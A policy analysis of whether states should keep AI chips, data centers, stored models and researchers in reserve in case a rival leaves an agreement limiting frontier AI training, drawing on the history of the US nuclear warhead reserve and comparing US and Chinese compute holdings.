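# Keeping AI capacity in reserve in case a rival leaves an agreement on AI limits

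## What it means to keep a reserve against a rival's exit

Several research groups have proposed international agreements under which states would stop or slow the training of the most capable AI systems. A state that joins such an agreement risks another member later leaving and resuming training. One way to prepare is to keep the means to resume training as well. This policy is a *hedge*, and the assets kept for it are a *reserve*, which consists of AI chips, data centers, stored copies of models, trained staff, and research programs that could be resumed. The United States hedges similarly with nuclear weapons, relying partly on its ability to rebuild forces it has given up.

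In the simplest case, two states have stopped frontier training, meaning the training of models at or beyond the highest level of capability anyone has reached. One of them then announces that it is leaving the agreement. The other can protest, impose sanctions or threaten force. It can also resume training, but only if it still has the chips and researchers to do so. The leaver can expect a long head start if the other state sold its chips and its researchers moved into other work years ago. But if the other state kept both, the leaver can expect a race, and may decide that leaving isn't worth it.

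### What a limit would restrict

AI systems improve because developers use more computation to train them and because researchers find better training methods, so a limit has to deal with both. The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The institute's paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes restrictions on training runs, chips and research.

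The proposed agreement would limit training runs by FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations they take. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already public when the agreement was proposed, took about four times the upper limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

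Such limits usually apply to compute, meaning chips and the computation they perform, because inspectors have a chance of finding it. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a supply chain with few producers. Research is much harder to police, but Scher and colleagues would restrict it anyway because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, training that takes 9,000 chips now would take 1,000 in two years, so a limit on training runs alone would protect less and less.

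A wary government would therefore most want to keep, as a hedge, the same chips that inspectors would most want to count.

No binding international limit on frontier AI was in force in December 2026. Governments have detailed proposals to consider, including the MIRI draft and Plan A, from the nonprofit AI Futures Project. Plan A calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Washington and Beijing have agreed on much less. Their September summit produced a channel for handling AI incidents and a plan for further talks, as Wu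 (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen two months later, President Trump opposed global AI rules while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### A timeline of an exit

Arguments about hedging depend on several lengths of time that are easy to confuse. To keep them apart, suppose that state A is about half a year ahead of state B when the limit takes effect, and that both have kept a reserve. The assumed lead is close to the real one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

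| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2028 | The limit takes effect, and A and B stop frontier training |
| January 1, 2030 | B decides to leave, gives four months' notice and begins to reactivate its reserve |
| May 1, 2030 | B's withdrawal takes effect, and B resumes training |
| July 1, 2030 | Last day on which A can decide to restart and still be training before B draws level |
| November 1, 2030 | B reaches the level at which A stopped |
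| May 1, 2031 | B has the capability that the limit existed to prevent |

Between January and May 2030, B turns its stored chips, old models and reassigned staff back into a working training program. This is *reconstitution*, and the four months it takes are B's *restart time*. B then trains for another six months, its *catch-up time*, to match A, which has not advanced since 2028. B's *breakout time* runs from its decision to leave until it reaches the dangerous capability. In this example, it is sixteen months.

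Catch-up time can be longer or shorter than A's lead. Gan (2026) explains why in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two AI powers. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has already found out, and the second source shrinks as the gap closes. Gan's follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that has halted, if it resumes training at the very start of the pause. Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips while they refrain from frontier training, so a follower that resumes later has more chips to use. After two years, the catch-up time falls to 5.74 months, although neither side's models have improved.

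The six months in the timeline is that figure, rounded. It deserves limited trust, because Gan took the model's twelve-month input from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and the speed of the decline depends on the assumption that compute doubles every six months. The finding that the time shrinks at all is more reliable, provided the chips keep accumulating.

A needs to know how long it can take to decide. B will catch up on November 1, and A needs four months to get its own training running, so A has to decide by July 1. The six months from B's announcement to that date are A's *response window*. Gan computes the window as catch-up time minus restart time, which gives only two months here, and the other four come from B's notice.

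Calling A "too late" assumes that it loses something it can't recover once B has passed it. If A trains much faster than B, it could fall behind for a while and still reach the dangerous capability first, so the deadline would be later than July. Whether a temporary lead is decisive depends on what a state could do with it while it lasts.

### Exit and secret violation

B might also have said nothing. Suppose it stays in the agreement and, on May 1, 2030, resumes training in a hidden facility. Every later date in the timeline stays where it was, and A must still decide by July 1. But A now has two months instead of six, and it has to use part of them to find out what B is doing. For A to be training again before B draws level, Gan's condition has to hold:

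detection delay + restart time < catch-up time

If A needs four months to restart training and B needs six to catch up, A must detect the violation in under two months. If detection takes three, A restarts training on December 1, a month after B has passed it.

A reserve helps against secret violation, since a shorter restart time leaves more time for detection, but it is no use until somebody notices the violation. Secret violation is mostly a problem for inspectors, intelligence services and whistleblowers, and most of the writing on verifying AI agreements deals with it. An *exit*, a party's open withdrawal, does not need to be detected. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for catching covert violations would not prevent overt ones, and for those they fall back on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. Exit is the better case for judging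 a reserve, because the outcome depends on what the remaining party can do and what the leaver expected it to do.

Exit is also likely to be legal. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mainly set out what happens when a single state wants to leave early. Finke expects governments to want a lawful way out of an AI agreement especially, because their views on AI's risks and benefits may change faster than their views on most other subjects, and a state without one is more likely to cheat.

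Finke recommends the four months' notice in the timeline because a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to train at the limit and start building a data center for them. The fastest such construction so far took around four months, and members need to be free of their obligations by the time the outsider is ready, so the notice period has to be short. A member that fears a rival's exit would be better served by a longer period, since each extra month of notice gives it another month to rebuild. Four months is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of a set of 86 international agreements that Finke cites.

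Finke also assumes that members have no technical means of switching off each other's chips. In that case, a state stays in the agreement mainly because leaving would damage its reputation. A rival's reserve would add a material reason to stay.

Exit and violation can be hard to tell apart. B could train in secret for five months and announce its withdrawal just before catching up with A. That would formally look like an exit, but it would already be too late for A to respond. States can also disagree about whether a withdrawal is valid. Finke notes, for example, that the United Nations does not recognize North Korea's departure from the NPT as legitimate.

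### The same reserve answers an exit and speeds one up

A's reserve consists of the same things as B's, although so far A's has looked protective and B's threatening. A's chips and staff take four months to get going whether A is responding to B's exit or leaving the agreement itself. A stopped training at a level that B, in the timeline, reaches six months before the dangerous capability. If A trains at B's pace, it also needs six months from that level, so its breakout time is ten months. If A spends money to cut its restart time from four months to two, purely to respond to B faster, its breakout time falls to eight months. As long as the reserve consists of assets that can train a frontier model, A can't shorten its restart time without also shortening its breakout time.

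We can see what this does to the agreement as a whole by comparing states that keep reserves with states that don't. In this example, a state without a reserve needs 24 months to restart, though it could need far longer. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more if the world had given up its AI chips and the industry that makes them. As before, B announces its exit on January 1, 2030, and the catch-up time stays at six months throughout.

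| Who kept a reserve | Last useful day for A to decide | B draws level with A | B has the dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | July 1, 2030 | November 1, 2030 | May 1, 2031 |
| Only A | March 1, 2032 | July 1, 2032 | January 1, 2033 |
| Only B | None (already past) | November 1, 2030 | May 1, 2031 |
| Neither | July 1, 2030 | July 1, 2032 | January 1, 2033 |

The row where only B has a reserve shows why governments would hedge. A doesn't get its training running again until January 2032, eight months after B has acquired the dangerous capability. No government would knowingly accept that position, so one that can't be sure what its rival has kept will want to keep a reserve of its own.

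When both governments reason this way, they end up in the top row, where both hold reserves. A has the same six months to decide as in the bottom row, where neither does, because its faster restart and B's cancel out. But B reaches the dangerous capability twenty months sooner. So does A, which may well get there first. If A responds on the day of B's announcement, it reaches the capability in November 2030 with reserves on both sides, and in July 2032 without them. Those twenty months are a loss for anyone who supported the limit because the capability is dangerous whoever builds it. In that time, other states could have talked B out of leaving or stopped it, or safety research could have gone further.

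The table takes B's exit as given, but a reserve is supposed to make that exit less likely. Reserves on both sides are worth having only if they reduce the chance of a collapse of the agreement enough to outweigh whatever harm the lost time would add to one. If losing twenty months would make a collapse twice as harmful, for example, reserves would have to cut the chance of a collapse by more than half.

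## How the United States keeps the ability to rebuild its nuclear forces

The United States has held a reserve of nuclear warheads since the early 1990s. For most of that time, officials have planned to replace much of the reserve with laboratories and factories that could make new warheads when needed. The factories still aren't ready, so the United States has kept the warheads.

*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads in February 2026, with about 1,770 of them deployed. Most of the rest were in storage, and the military could load them onto missiles and bombers, a step known as *upload*. The Washington Times (2026) reported a reserve of about 1,930 warheads, plus another 1,300 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

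### Why the United States has a reserve

During the Cold War, the United States kept few spare warheads because it could make new ones. *National Security and Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (2008), a joint paper by Secretary of Energy Bodman and Secretary of Defense Gates, describes the old system. Warheads had a design life of 10 to 15 years, and factories routinely replaced them with newer models. If one type turned out to be faulty, the factories could fix it quickly, and the deployed force was large enough to manage in the meantime.

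In 1989 the U.S. government closed Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made *pits*, the plutonium cores that start a nuclear weapon's explosion. President George H. W. Bush halted the development and production of new warheads in 1991 and 1992, and President Clinton announced an indefinite moratorium on nuclear testing in 1993. By then workers had finished only about a third of the W88 warheads planned for submarine missiles, according to *Responsive Infrastructure* (Scheber, 2025).

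The Clinton administration responded with a strategy called "lead and hedge", set out in the 1994 Nuclear Posture Review. These reviews are the Pentagon's periodic statements of what nuclear weapons are for and how many it needs. The United States would lead in reducing deployed weapons, and would hedge by storing warheads and keeping missiles and bombers that had room for them. This made some of the reductions easy to reverse. A missile built for several warheads might now carry only one, but more could be added from storage.

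The next administration wanted to go back to relying on factories. Its December 2001 review proposed a "New Triad" to replace the traditional triad of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. The first part was all strike weapons, nuclear and conventional, and the second was defenses. The third was *responsive infrastructure*, meaning laboratories, factories and staff able to produce or modify nuclear weapons when circumstances change. Under the review's plan, the infrastructure had a decade to be ready. Over roughly the same period, deployed strategic warheads would fall to between 1,700 and 2,200.

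Bodman and Gates explain that the government was keeping more reserve warheads than it wanted because it couldn't make new ones, and that it would retire many of them once it could. This plan relied on the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design intended to be easier to manufacture, which the United States never built.

President Obama's 2010 review repeated the offer. As the country restored its factories, it could "begin to shift away from retaining large numbers of non-deployed warheads". *Hedging Nuclear Deterrence* (Boyd, 2014) suggests that the offer was partly political, because the promise of new factories gave the administration some cover for reducing warheads. Republicans in Congress obtained a commitment to modernize the factories in exchange for ratifying New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian deployed strategic weapons.

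Later reviews kept this aim, but the country made little progress toward it. The Trump administration's 2018 review found that the infrastructure was still far from responsive. The Biden administration's 2022 review stopped listing "hedging against an uncertain future" as a role of nuclear weapons, but the country kept its reserve. A year later, a bipartisan commission set up by Congress called working factories a necessary part of the hedge. In 2026 the Pentagon chose to conduct a "nuclear strategy review" rather than a more formal posture review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

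### Faulty warheads and changed rivals

The military might need reserve warheads for two reasons. The *technical hedge* covers a fault that engineers find in one type of deployed warhead. The military would replace that type with another from the reserve, so the deployed total would stay the same. The *geopolitical hedge* covers a rival that turns hostile or builds up its forces. The military would then load reserve warheads in addition to those already deployed.

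The two hedges need somewhat different reserves. A technical hedge needs variety because more warheads of the same design may have the same fault, which is why Bodman and Gates wanted to keep several types in stock. A geopolitical hedge needs enough warheads, and enough room on missiles and bombers, to enlarge the force before the rival gains an advantage.

Only the geopolitical hedge is a model for AI reserves, because a state in an AI agreement would be guarding against a rival's decision to leave. The estimate of 1,930 reserve warheads covers both kinds of hedge, so it overstates what the United States has set aside against Russia and China.

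The 2010 review's offer to keep fewer stored warheads also looks more limited once we separate hedging against technical problems from hedging against a rival's buildup. The passage that made the offer described the stored warheads as a technical hedge. Boyd points out that another passage extended the idea to "future threats", but that promise is much harder to keep. A country with several types of warhead can wait some years for its factories to fix one type, but it may not have years to respond once a rival has begun to build up.

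### Loading stored warheads

The government can enlarge its deployed force from storage or from the factory. Storage is faster, though "fast" here usually means months or years.

| Task | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Put more of the deployed force on alert | A few weeks to months | Bodman and Gates |
| Return a "near-term" reserve warhead to service | 6 to 24 months | Boyd |
| Return an "extended" reserve warhead to service | 24 to 60 months | Boyd |
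| Adapt an existing warhead to a new purpose | 18 months (official goal in 2004) | Boyd |
| Design and produce a new warhead | 3 to 4 years (official goal in 2004) | Boyd |
| Replace a stockpile of 3,500 warheads at 80 pits a year | 58 years (estimate in 2008) | Bodman and Gates |

The quickest of these steps adds no warheads. It can involve sending more submarines to sea or getting bombers ready to take off.

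The United States could add warheads to many of its missiles, which is called uploading, because they carry fewer than they can hold. Payne and Schneider (2025), in *Deterrence Requirements and Low-Cost Nuclear Upload Options*, report that the Trident missiles on submarines could go from about 960 warheads to 1,626, and the land-based Minuteman missiles from about 400 to 1,000. Together, these increases would nearly double the number of warheads on missiles, from 1,360 to 2,626. The Federation of American Scientists' *America's Nuclear Weapons Arsenal 2024* (2024) gives a lower estimate of several hundred added warheads for both the United States and Russia.

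To upload a missile, the military first has to get a stored warhead into working order. That can mean adding fresh tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion and decays by about 5 percent a year. The warhead then goes to the missile or submarine base, where a trained crew installs it. Some Minuteman missiles would also need a different payload bus, the part that carries several warheads and releases them one at a time. The Air Force was ready to make these changes if ordered, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, published around the time New START expired. But it was unclear how long the Minuteman work would take, what it would cost, or whether enough suitable warheads were available.

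Bombers are cheaper to return to a nuclear role. The Air Force estimated that restoring nuclear weapons to some of its B-52s would cost $4.5 million, as Albon reported in *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (2024). But the bombers would also need additional cruise missiles, which Payne and Schneider don't expect until a new model enters service in 2030.

Upload is harder than officials have sometimes suggested. William Perry, a former defense secretary, told the Senate in 2010 that the United States could rapidly upload thousands of warheads. Boyd doubts this, because the military has a limited number of trained crews, vehicles and tools. Boyd thinks upload would probably come too late to affect a crisis lasting weeks or even several months. Upload is still the quickest way to add warheads. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that wants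 Congress to support upload, argues that the alternatives are limited or would take years (NIPP 2025).

### What happened to the factories

A new warhead needs parts from several places. Los Alamos in New Mexico is supposed to make the pits. The Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which already handles tritium, is supposed to help later. Oak Ridge in Tennessee makes the uranium and lithium parts that produce most of the explosive yield. Other components come from Kansas City and Sandia National Laboratories. A long delay at one site can hold up the whole warhead, and some sites are in poor condition. Oak Ridge still processes uranium in a building completed in 1945. Its replacement should open in 2029, followed by a new lithium plant in 2031.

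Pits are the biggest shortfall. At the height of the Cold War, the United States made between 1,000 and 2,000 a year. The most productive period since Rocky Flats closed was from 2007 to 2011, when Los Alamos made 31. The government has repeatedly set higher targets and missed them. In 2015 it planned to be able to make 50 to 80 a year at Los Alamos by 2023. The law now requires a capacity of at least 80 a year by 2030, which Scheber expects the government to reach in about 2035.

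The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the government, predicted this delay in 2019, when it concluded that none of the available options could deliver 80 pits a year by 2030. Los Alamos was then due to reach 30 a year in 2026, and that date has since slipped to 2028. Savannah River is supposed to supply at least 50 a year, but the government doesn't expect production there to start until 2035. Los Alamos did make a pit in 2024 that passed inspection for use in the stockpile. It was for the W87, a warhead for land-based missiles.

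Even a factory that met the legal target of 80 pits a year would add warheads slowly. Payne and Schneider's upload figures add up to 1,266 extra warheads, and making the pits for that many would take almost sixteen years.

Money and management explain part of the delay, but the government also lost skills that were hard to recover. When it moved welding machines from Rocky Flats to Los Alamos, they stopped producing acceptable welds, even though the work and some of the operators were the same. Engineers eventually traced the problem to the lower air pressure at Los Alamos, which is at a higher altitude. They hadn't known that plutonium welding was so sensitive to air pressure.

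The best-known loss of manufacturing knowledge involves Fogbank, a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine missiles. When the United States began refurbishing the W76 in the 2000s, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons factories, found that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that NNSA had kept few records of the process from the 1980s and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Even after engineers rebuilt the process, they had trouble reproducing the material because the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity that modern purification removed. Better records might not have prevented this problem, since the original workers didn't know that the impurity mattered.

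Bodman and Gates worried about the same kind of loss among warhead designers. By 2008 the United States hadn't designed a new warhead since the 1980s or built one since the early 1990s. Its experienced designers were retiring, and they had few projects on which to train their successors.

The government had tried to protect this expertise. When budgets fell in the early 1990s, the Department of Energy favored the laboratories over the factories, and it later gave them powerful lasers, X-ray machines and supercomputers to attract scientists. Scheber considers the effort successful overall. Yet the laboratories have not taken a new design from concept to production in decades, so they have little recent practice with the task that a responsive infrastructure is supposed to perform. In its defense act for 2016, Congress set up a program to exercise the full range of skills. According to Scheber,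 NNSA acknowledges the instruction in its annual reports but does not describe any specific action to carry it out.

### Can factories replace stored warheads?

Supporters of responsive infrastructure think a country can safely keep fewer warheads if it can make more in time. Linton Brooks, who headed NNSA under President George W. Bush, said in 2004 that the United States could reduce its stockpile much further if it could produce warheads "on a timescale in which geopolitical threats could emerge". Joseph Martz, a materials scientist at Los Alamos, thought the ability to rebuild could provide a growing share of deterrence as stockpiles shrank. But he acknowledged there was no agreement on how quickly the country would have to rebuild, or how many weapons it would need.

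The United States hasn't tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and each refurbishment takes a warhead a little further from the design that was tested. Bodman and Gates feared that these changes would gradually erode confidence in the old warheads. The risk affects the reserve as well as the deployed force. Adding more old warheads doesn't remove it, but working factories could build replacements for both.

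Boyd mainly objects that factories are too slow to respond to a new threat. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union went from partitioning Poland together to fighting each other in about 20 months. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly raised the prospect of nuclear war one week after American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Boyd also doubts that the official goals were realistic. The government wanted to be able to produce a new warhead in three to four years, but had taken 11 years to make and certify a replacement pit for an existing warhead, the W88.

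A government may also lose time deciding whether to expand warhead production. Intelligence agencies often disagree about what a rival is doing, and expanding production is expensive and could alarm other states. If the rival openly left a treaty, the government would have less doubt, but it would still have to judge what the rival planned to do next.

Boyd has further reasons for preferring existing weapons. An enemy could destroy the factories in a first strike, since there would be only a few of them, at known locations. Allies who depend on American protection might find a promise to build warheads less reassuring than the warheads themselves. Spending on spare capacity could reduce the budget for maintaining the deployed force, and rebuilding during a crisis could provoke the other side to do the same. Boyd doesn't claim to know the best mix of stored warheads and factories, and only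 asks that anyone who wants to change the present mix first show that the alternative is better.

How quickly a hedge must work depends on what the rival does. If Russia deployed its stored warheads over a year or two, the United States could match it in time only by deploying its own. China's buildup has been much slower. Bodman and Gates were already describing it in 2008, and it was still under way in 2026. Factories could have helped the United States respond to that buildup if they had been ready by about 2011, as the 2001 review intended. The case for factories is therefore reasonable in a slow competition, but the United States hasn't managed to build them.

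Exit from an AI agreement would probably be closer to the Russian case. State B's breakout time in the earlier example was only sixteen months. In that time, the United States might return a near-term reserve warhead to service, but it almost certainly wouldn't finish building a new factory.

### After New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, but it didn't limit stored warheads. When it expired in February 2026, both countries became free to load stored warheads onto their missiles and bombers. If reserves discourage a rival from building up, the period since then would be a natural place to look for the effect, since each country knew the other could respond in kind.

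As far as is publicly known, neither country had uploaded warheads by late 2026. The evidence for the United States is indirect. In August, the Arms Control Association's article on the strategy review put the arsenal at about 1,800 promptly deliverable warheads, close to the deployed total that Kristensen and colleagues had estimated in February. On October 28, Balzer (2026) wrote in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the Trump administration "would be right to upload warheads", which suggests that it hadn't yet done so on a large scale, though a small upload could have gone unnoticed.

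Even less evidence is available for Russia. The estimates that The Washington Times reported in June showed both countries' stockpiles roughly stable, but they covered 2025, when the treaty was still in force. Stockpile totals also wouldn't show an upload, because uploading moves warheads from storage to missiles without changing the total number.

Even if both sides did hold back, it would be hard to credit the upload hedge, because there are other explanations. One is that ten months is too short, since even a near-term reserve warhead can take two years to return to service. Another is that the Pentagon may be losing interest in a larger strategic force. Its review was considering less emphasis on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy much of an enemy's nuclear force before the enemy can use it. That requirement ties the number of American warheads to the number of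 enemy weapons. Relaxing it could remove the justification for the immediate expansion that some members of Congress wanted, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026).

No new agreement has replaced the treaty. At their November summit in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

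China's nuclear buildup is some evidence against the idea that such a posture restrains rivals. Bodman and Gates expected the planned American force to discourage other countries from starting a nuclear competition. They also expected that if a country tried to catch up, the United States would have time to notice and could reverse some of its reductions. China expanded its arsenal anyway. This is an imperfect test of the reserve, because Bodman and Gates were relying mainly on the deployed warheads to discourage competitors, and because China had no New START limits to leave. But if a large deployed force backed by a reserve didn't stop China's buildup, it is hard to argue that the reserve alone would have.

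The end of New START is also a weak guide to what would happen if a state left an AI agreement. The treaty expired for both parties on the same day, so neither had to decide whether to respond to the other's withdrawal. Both also still had large deployed forces, so if Russia had added warheads to its missiles first, the United States could have waited a year or more to respond without losing its ability to retaliate. A state that has stopped frontier training may not be able to wait that long if a few months' lead in AI turns out to be decisive.

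## What an AI reserve would contain and how fast it could restart

The timeline of state B's exit assumed that either side could restart frontier training in four months. A real state might need much more or much less time, depending on what it had kept. If its companies were still running AI services for the public, they could start moving chips from those services to training within hours. A state whose researchers had found other jobs might need most of a year.

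The figures below are rough, and those for researchers are assumptions.

| Asset | Restart time | Decay | Upkeep | Visibility to inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips serving customers | Hours to days | Companies keep replacing them | Customers pay | Easy to count, but their use is harder to check |
| Chips in storage | 6 weeks to 6 months, if a data center is ready | Newer chips outclass them within a few years | $1.75 billion a year in lost rent per 100,000 H100s | Easy to count if declared |
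| Finished but empty data centers | Up to 5 months | Slow | $14 billion per gigawatt to build, plus maintenance | Visible to satellites |
| Chip factories | None if still running, years if new | Slow while running, faster after closure | Sales of permitted chips can pay | Few and large |
| Stored models and training code | Weeks | Models last, but code needs updating | Very little | Copies are easy to hide |
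| Researchers | None if retained, 6 months if dispersed | Skills fade over years | $1 billion a year per 1,000 people | Easy to identify, but what they know is hard to check |
| Permitted research | Already running | None while it continues | Chips and salaries | Small experiments are easy to hide |

### Chips that serve customers

AI companies use chips to develop models and to run finished models for customers (called *inference* or serving). The MIRI draft treaty would stop frontier training but let companies keep serving their existing models. Since the same chips can do both jobs, a company that stopped training would still have a large reserve of chips it could train on, even if it never meant to keep one.

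Customers would pay for the upkeep of an AI company's chips, and they would complain if the chips stopped working. A stored nuclear warhead, by contrast, is no use to civilians, and the government has to pay to keep it in working order.

This reserve would be very large. OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The five leading American developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the resources behind AI development, estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025.

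Some smaller companies already switch chips routinely between research and serving customers. Runway, which makes AI video tools, lends chips to its researchers at night, when it has fewer customers to serve. *Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) reports that moving a server from one job to the other takes 20 to 60 minutes. The delay arises mainly because Runway keeps its research and customer systems separate. Krea, another maker of AI media tools, runs both on the same machines. When researchers want all the chips for a training run, Krea gives them the chips and sends customers' requests to outside providers (Menezes, Beddow and Petrescu, *Train in cluster, infer anywhere*).

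A frontier developer would probably need longer. Training a large model takes many thousands of chips with fast connections between them, while serving one needs only small groups, so a company that had given up training might have spread its chips over many sites. It also might not control all the chips that run its models. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developers may be unable to redirect those chips to research. For OpenAI, these could amount to as much as a quarter of its own fleet. A few days is a reasonable guess for a company that had kept its large clusters together, but no frontier developer has stopped training for years and then resumed.

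An agreement could slow the switch from serving customers to training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data freely with each other but send very little outside the group. The data they could send out would be enough to answer customers in text but too little for efficient training across many groups. A state that wanted to resume training would first have to restore the connections, and inspectors could watch for that.

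Without such limits, inspectors would have a harder job. They could count the chips in a known data center and use cameras to check that none were removed, but they couldn't tell from the chips whether the company was keeping them for its customers or for a restart.

### Stored chips and empty data centers

A government could also put chips in "cold storage", as Plan A proposes. These would take longer to bring back than chips already in use. Epoch AI assumes that new chips start operating between six weeks and six months after they are sold. Stored chips would need much of the same transport, installation and testing, so restarting them would probably take about as long.

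That assumes a data center is ready for them. If the building is finished but empty, fitting it out, installing the racks and connecting the network typically takes about 150 days, the figure Epoch AI uses to estimate when new sites will open. Building from scratch usually takes much longer. The four-month record that Finke used to set a notice period is exceptional, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site would take 12 months (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear power plant). GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for sites on this scale.

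A state that stored its chips but gave up its data centers could therefore lose a year or more. It would do better to keep the buildings and their power supply, which also cost less than the computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else.

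The main cost of storing chips is the income they could have earned. In 2024, renting an H100 cost a little over $2 an hour. At $2 an hour, an owner who left 100,000 of them idle would lose about $1.75 billion a year in income, before subtracting the savings on electricity and other running costs.

Large data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Governments have better satellites, and they also have intelligence agencies. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect that states can see, without their rivals' cooperation, roughly how much those rivals are investing in compute and power, but can't reliably learn what the chips are computing.

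### How quickly the hardware ages

The United States still has warheads whose designs date from the 1980s, but AI chips lose much of their military or commercial advantage within a few years because newer ones are so much better. Nvidia's GB200, from a generation that went on sale around the end of 2024, does about 2.5 times as much work as an H100 while using about 1.4 times as much power.

Data centers are also getting larger. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued for two years, a reserve that began as the world's largest data center would end up with less than a tenth of the new record holder's capacity.

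The old chips would still work, and companies keep chips in use for several years. How much their age matters depends on what the rival has. Neither side would fall behind if both stopped installing new chips, because their reserves would age together. If both kept installing them, as Gan assumes, a stored reserve would become a shrinking share of the computing capacity each side could use.

Meanwhile, if research continued, better training methods would make the same chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly fall in compute requirements, the lowest of the estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026), which go up to sixtyfold. A government's old chips could therefore still train a model that the agreement was meant to prevent, even though the government might dismiss them as useless in a race against a better-equipped rival.

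### Chip factories

Chip factories matter more in a long race than in a quick restart. In the timeline, B catches up with A ten months after announcing its exit and reaches the dangerous capability six months after that. During those 16 months, both sides would rely mostly on the chips they already had and the output of factories already running, because a new factory would probably open too late to help.

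Inspectors would have few AI chip factories to watch. The companies that run them also make chips for phones and ordinary computers, so most agreements would leave much of their equipment and workforce in place.

The United States and its allies would have an advantage in chip production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't obtain foreign memory chips. However, Nvidia depends heavily on factories in Taiwan, which the United States doesn't control and might lose access to in a crisis with China.

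### American and Chinese reserves

If an agreement had frozen chip stocks at the end of 2025, the American reserve would have been far larger than the Chinese one. Five American companies owned more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese share was about a million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI alone was using. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

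Other sources give China a larger share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at around 11 percent, measured by electrical power instead of computing capacity. That is compatible with the lower figure because Chinese chips do less computing with the same power. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents running on 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which is about half the compute per megawatt of OpenAI's fleet. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gave China 15 percent, based on an earlier dataset.

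The countries' best models are much closer. In April 2026, CAISI, a U.S. government center that evaluates AI, found that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Finke estimated the gap at seven months. By July, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) described China as only a few months behind.

If both countries stopped now, each could store a model close to the frontier, but the United States would have more than ten times as much compute as China to improve its model. China would still have enough to restart. Epoch estimates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, though GPT-4 dates from 2023 and frontier models now take far more compute.

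### Stored models and the people who made them

A trained model consists of *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. A company that keeps the weights can continue training from them instead of starting again. The weights take up little space, cost almost nothing to store and don't wear out. An inspector could watch a company delete a set of weights but couldn't be sure that no copy remained.

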